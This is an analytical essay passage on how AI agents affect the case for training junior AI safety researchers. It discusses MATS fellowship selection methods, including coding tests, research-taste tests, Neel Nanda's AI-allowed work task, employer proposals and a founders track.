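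So a lot depends on r, which has to keep falling for the junior to remain the cheaper option. If the next agents halve every other number in the comparison, the junior costs less only while r is under 3.5. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought r was high. They said junior engineers often accept what an AI writes without questioning it and build tangled code that someone else has to rewrite, while experienced engineers notice the bad design and correct the agent.

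### Fewer juniors and more agenda-setters

The best argument for taking fewer juniors is that agents make good research ideas more valuable. A Connector with a new agenda used to need a team to test it, and now needs a few weeks and a computing budget. The MATS report suggests that producing people who set agendas may be worth more to the field than producing more people to work on existing ones. In a later comment, MATS added that the AI companies are now looking for people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator. Some people suggested that new agendas combined with automated research could speed up the whole field.

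Experienced people also take up less of supervisors' time, which is the field's scarcest resource. Someone who works independently doesn't need the 8 hours of supervision in the comparison, and may not need their work rechecked either.

MATS has acted on this argument with its Residency, a programme for experienced researchers that opened for applications in August 2026. It will take up to 30 Residents a year for 6 to 24 months, in three tracks. One is for established researchers moving into AI safety from neighbouring fields, and MATS says it is not for people new to research. Another offers a two-year staff role to people who want to develop their own agenda outside a university. The third is for people founding a new agenda or organisation, and it excludes anyone who wants to join an existing one.

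Agenda-setters start as juniors, so a field that takes fewer juniors now would probably have fewer agenda-setters in five years. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Ryan Kidd whether Connectors come through MATS, Kidd named Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and, to some extent, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and guessed that there were dozens more. This argument against taking fewer juniors is weaker if such people would have set agendas anyway, and Kidd says MATS's main job with the most talented people is to get out of their way. But even they needed money, contacts and somewhere to start, and nobody can reliably pick them out in advance.

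It is also unclear whether the field lacks ideas. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, which describes a new fellowship track, claims that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. The case for training more agenda-setters rests on nearly the opposite claim. Both could be true of different kinds of ideas. For example, the field might need people to run a scheme for recruiting security engineers, and new ideas for detecting hidden goals. But if the field is limited more by managers than by ideas, more agenda-setters would mostly produce agendas that nobody has time to carry out.

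MATS has places for both juniors and agenda-setters. Its Residency adds thirty places a year to its fellowship places, about a twelfth of the number of fellows it can take in three full programmes.

### As many juniors as before, supervising agents

The case for keeping juniors, or taking more of them, rests on the last column of the table. Suppose a senior has 60 hours for research over six weeks. Alone with agents, the senior finishes three tasks, worth 300. With juniors and four hours of rechecking per task, the same 60 hours cover five tasks, worth 500. Subtracting 50 for the juniors' ten weeks of work leaves 450, which is 50% more than the senior produces alone. This gain depends on the team having more tasks worth doing, and the backlogs that employers described in 2024 suggest that many teams have them.

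In this arrangement, a junior writes specifications, runs agents and checks their output, and brings the mentor only the work that passes. Kidd expects something like this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that checking AI output in critical situations will remain very important, as will building pipelines that process the output more efficiently. He also warned that Iterators who don't work on managing people and AI systems will be "left in the lurch" as the field's needs change.

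The programmer Kent Beck argues, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, that AI has made hiring juniors a better bet for software companies. A company loses money on a junior at first and hopes to earn it back once the junior is good. Beck thinks AI shortens the time this takes. A junior who used to spend three hours finding out which API to use now spends twenty minutes evaluating options that an AI has found, and uses the saved time to learn.

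In terms of the hiring model from the previous section, Beck claims that agents raise λ, the rate at which juniors become seniors. The trials on learning suggest that agents can also lower it when juniors ask the AI just to do the work rather than explain it. This doesn't really contradict Beck, whose claim is about AI "used well". But a company can't assume the saved time will go into learning, since a manager under pressure will be tempted to fill it with another task.

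MATS still follows this position when it chooses fellows. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. That makes more sense if agents can make up for much of the engineering experience these fellows lack. Since MATS exists to train people, we should expect it to believe that training is worthwhile.

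Nobody has shown that juniors are good at supervising agents. Employers told MATS that juniors weren't, and *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* includes a fellow's account of trying to supervise four experiments at once and finding critical flaws in all of them. A junior doesn't save a mentor any work if the mentor has to redo the junior's checks.

A junior can bring evidence that takes less time to check than the work itself. A mentor would need hours to read the code of the medical-advice project, but only ten minutes to check the result of a known-answer control and read 20 answers chosen at random. Juniors can learn to prepare such evidence, so the case for hiring them depends partly on whether programmes teach them how.

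### Give the untried ideas straight to agents

LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, has many suggestions for experiments that nobody has run. Competent researchers have their own ideas and don't much want to sort through other people's. A more radical proposal is to have an AI collect these suggestions and run every experiment that looks feasible.

At best, this would take none of the juniors' time, and none of the mentors' until there were results to look at. It would also use ideas the field has already produced. Some are good but were never tested because the people who had them couldn't code or had no time, and agents remove those obstacles.

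The main objection to the proposal is that AI lacks research taste. The person who made the proposal agrees, and doubts that even Claude Mythos could do the job. A forum post usually leaves out most of the details, so the AI would have to fill them in and change the plan when it noticed a flaw. After thousands of experiments, it would have to recognise the few exciting results and explain them clearly enough for a person to verify. Improving a model's benchmark score takes much less taste, because the score shows whether a change helped.

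One commenter on the proposal wrote that when Claude works without feedback, it sometimes sets itself a test that doesn't matter, fails it and gives up. At other times it doesn't realise that what it found is useless, perhaps because it simplified the experiment along the way. The commenter thinks Claude mostly lacks a deep understanding of why anyone cares about the experiment. The agents in the Princeton-led test failed in much the same way, dropping good ideas after small, badly chosen tests. Another commenter repeated the objection that alignment is short of concepts, not experiments.

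An AI with some taste could save people time by screening results, but how much depends heavily on how many poor ones it lets through. Suppose the forum holds 1,000 untried ideas, of which 20 would give a worthwhile result, and agents run them all. If a person needs two hours to judge each result, judging them all takes 2,000 hours. Suppose the AI picks out 80% of the worthwhile results but also flags 10% of the others. A person then has 16 good results and 98 poor ones to judge, which takes 228 hours, or about 14 hours for each good result. If the AI flags 30% of the others, that rises to about 39 hours.

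With the better filter, the plan could be well worth doing. But it would take 228 hours, about six weeks of full-time work, from someone who can tell a real result from a broken experiment. The proposal would therefore replace the junior who runs the experiments with one who sorts them. The share of good ideas might also be lower than 2%, since people tend to run their best ideas themselves and post the rest.

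### A research task with any AI allowed

If a junior is worth taking only when their work needs little rechecking, fellowships should select for that, and the best way to judge it is to watch applicants do research with agents.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes fellows through MATS using his own selection process. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then write up what they learned. They can use AI for anything, and Nanda strongly recommends it because he wants to know how well they would do research with the tools they would actually use. They remain responsible for the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like unedited AI text. Ideally, he learns something new from an applicant who states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly.

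About 32 people then join a five-week online exploration phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight of them for the 12-week research phase, based largely on the sprint. He ran the exploration phase in autumn 2025 and repeated it for summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025).

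The task tests both research taste and verification, since an applicant can fail by choosing a dull problem or by believing a false result. Kidd says tasks like this are in some ways MATS's favourite kind of evaluation because they are so close to the real research, but that they are hard for some other mentors to run.

The evidence that this way of selecting fellows works is encouraging but indirect. Nanda reported in August 2025 that almost all his recent fellows had published a conference paper as joint first author, and that five of his eight fellows that summer had started with little interpretability experience. But he also supervised those fellows for 12 weeks, and we don't know how the two dozen people he turned down would have done with the same help. Some of them clearly could do research. Five found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten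 unsuccessful applicants write papers based on their sprints. So the task and the sprint seem to find capable people, but the final cut is much less certain, and Nanda calls his own assessments "super noisy".

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS's unsigned review of the summer 2026 admissions, offers partly circular evidence that the task finds people whom application forms miss. Fourteen of Nanda's trainees had failed the programme's central review, yet mentors later ranked eight of them (57%). Most of the eight were ranked through Nanda's own process, so the result mainly shows that he agreed with his own earlier judgement.

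Applicants may also need less skill to pass the task now. When Nanda wrote his advice in 2025, he recommended the editor Cursor and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the agents of 2026 can produce a whole write-up from a short request. Experts who closely read the AI-written papers in the Princeton-led test were not fooled, but reviewers with many applications have less time for each.

### Coding tests that forbid AI

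Most MATS applicants face the opposite rule. Under MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a test or form explicitly allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. MATS itself uses language models to screen and score applications. MATS's review of past admissions found that applicants whose text looked AI-written seemed to be at a disadvantage even though there was no stated penalty, and recommended a more explicit policy.

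According to MATS, empirical applicants who advance to the work test also take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Around New Year 2026, Kidd said the programme's coding tests detected AI use, and he advised applicants to be able to code without it, "at least for the time being". MATS was considering tests that allow AI, but he said they are harder to design and check.

These tests measure fast, unaided programming, which MATS in 2024 treated as a mark of a strong Iterator. Its own data now give little support for that. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three cohorts before summer 2026, all of which took the same test from the company CodeSignal. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among admitted fellows, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was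 −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, each of which had 57 to 71 fellows with both measures. MATS's reviewers concluded that the programme should drop the test or give it less weight.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because only admitted fellows have mentor ratings. Suppose a programme marks applicants out of ten for coding and for research, and admits everyone with a total of at least 14. A fellow with 10 for coding may have only 4 for research, while one with 5 for coding must have at least 9. Even if both skills mattered equally, the better coders in the cohort could look no better overall. So we can't infer from the correlations what would happen if MATS admitted people who can't code at all.

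The review of the summer 2026 admissions also contains a result in the test's favour. MATS sent 14 applicants on to mentors only because of their high CodeSignal scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. The test probably finds some good applicants with unimpressive CVs, though the people mentors rank won't necessarily do good research.

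Another argument for testing people without AI is that juniors who can't debug by themselves may not notice when an agent's experiment is broken. Debugging was the skill that suffered most in the trial of programmers learning a new library. But a test of how quickly someone writes code measures this only indirectly. A test closer to r would give applicants a finished experiment with three planted flaws, allow any tool, and count the flaws they find and the false alarms they raise.

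Other employers are changing their tests too. In interviews for certain roles, the software company Datadog may expect candidates to use AI, and judges how effectively they do it. It also warns candidates that they will have to answer live questions about any take-home work. The World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* describes a similar problem in hiring research assistants in economics. The Bank's Development Impact department used to give applicants a dataset and a time limit, and took working code as a reasonable sign of skill.

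### When AI passes the taste test

When choosing fellows for its summer 2026 programme, MATS also tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took the test, and their scores were about as good as MATS's overall application score at predicting whether a mentor would rank them. Both did only moderately better than chance, with a ranked applicant outscoring an unranked one about 63% of the time. The two scores were almost unrelated, so in principle they should predict better together. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, combining them did improve the prediction slightly, but the gain was small enough to be luck.

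Most importantly, the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by the 55 people in the top grade. Mentors ranked 26 of those 55, but only 3 of the 24 flagged applicants.

AI can do very well on a written test of taste, even though agents show poor taste when they run a research project for six days. The test probably measures whether someone can write a sensible assessment of a plan, which is a different skill from knowing when to abandon your own. Some of the 24 may have had good taste anyway, and the mentors' low opinion of them doesn't tell us much, because the mentors could see the flag. Any applicants MATS failed to catch are presumably in the top grade, so the score will mean less each year unless a person also questions each applicant.

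### What employers asked for

Application forms seem able to predict only a limited amount about how fellows will perform, however good the tests are. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates that application data could explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The most consistent predictor, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, was a reviewer's score for publications. That favours people who have already done research, and it may become less reliable as agents make papers easier to produce. If forms explain so little, programmes will learn more from watching people work, and most of the employers' proposals in the MATS report of late 2025 are ways to do that.

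One proposal was a work trial of about four weeks, used only to find out who works well in a particular organisation. Employers thought it would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, though the trials would produce less research. A normal fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, so the shorter length could account for only about a threefold increase, and the rest would have to come from savings elsewhere. The bigger problem is that a senior researcher has to supervise each trial. If a trial takes eight senior hours, screening 40 people instead of ten takes 320 hours instead of 80, and the field is short of senior researchers' time.

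Employers in the report also made the opposite complaint, that a three-month project often can't show whether a fellow can work independently or does good work only with a mentor close by. A four-week trial is unlikely to show that any better. It could show whether someone can turn a clear specification into a trustworthy result, and with agents there is time for several attempts in four weeks, where there used to be time for one. Nobody has yet compared trial results with later performance. The closest thing to a working example is Nanda's exploration phase.

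Employers want a longer look at candidates, and MATS extensions can provide one. But MATS says more than 80% of fellows get an extension, so employers can't learn much about a fellow from that fact alone. They might learn more from what the fellow does with the extra time.

Another proposal was that mentors write a structured evaluation of every fellow at the end of the fellowship, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers already rely on recommendations from people they trust, and they find ordinary academic references useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A standard form would let them compare fellows from different mentors.

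MATS mentors already fill in something similar, rating fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether these ratings measure separate things. If the ratings were unrelated, the strongest common factor would account for about a quarter of the variation among fellows. It accounted for 60% to 69% in four cohorts. Either fellows who are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, or mentors form a general impression and base all four ratings on it. The analysis favours the second explanation, but the data fit both.

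An employer could still use the general impression, as long as mentors applied the same standard, but shouldn't read much into the difference between a fellow's 8 for taste and 7 for independence. Specific questions might work better. A mentor could report how many of the fellow's results turned out to be wrong and who noticed. That is close to measuring r, and is harder to inflate out of kindness. MATS has also tried grading the research plans that fellows write during the programme, but found only a weak and decreasing correlation between the grades and mentors' ratings.

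Employers also wanted fellows to practise in large shared codebases, proposing changes, working around existing systems and coordinating with other engineers. This trains the skill that the AI companies found missing. Agents also still need help with this work, since they succeed much less often inside company systems than on clean benchmarks. No study has tested whether such practice gets fellows hired or makes them better at directing agents. The engineer at the Brazilian bank gives a reason for doubt, because the agents there didn't know about undocumented agreements between the bank's systems. Fellows can learn how to look for such agreements in a practice codebase, but they have to learn the actual agreements on the job.

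### A track for founders and managers

MATS says that organisations are increasingly short of management, and that money is growing faster than the field's ability to spend it. It responded to the management shortage with a Founding and Field-Building track, which it first ran in the programme that began on September 28, 2026. Fellows in the track build and launch something new, with regular guidance from people who have founded or run organisations.

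The projects vary a lot. One mentor offers work on headhunting, large prizes for useful research, and operations for a growing alignment team. Another mentor's fellows spend the first week or two working out what to build and the rest of the programme building it. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit concerned with the interests of AI systems, wants generalists to run events and help its researchers. Halcyon wants someone to go through thousands of people in its database and match them with the new companies it backs.

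The track selects for initiative and the ability to manage people, judged mainly by what applicants have already done. One mentor's examples of suitable backgrounds are helping to scale a start-up as an early employee, spending five years at a top consultancy with unusually fast promotion, and leading a research fellowship. Few displaced Iterators in their first two years of research have comparable experience, so the track mostly brings in other people.

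It is too early to tell whether the MATS track works, because the first cohort's main programme ends on December 4, 2026. MATS alumni had already founded organisations such as Apollo Research without the track, so a count of new organisations won't show what it added unless MATS also knows how many its fellows would have started anyway. Some of the fellows' work, like junior research, is also exposed to automation. For example, searching a database of thousands of people for good matches is specified well enough that an agent can do a first pass overnight, though the fellow would still have to persuade the people on the list to take the jobs.
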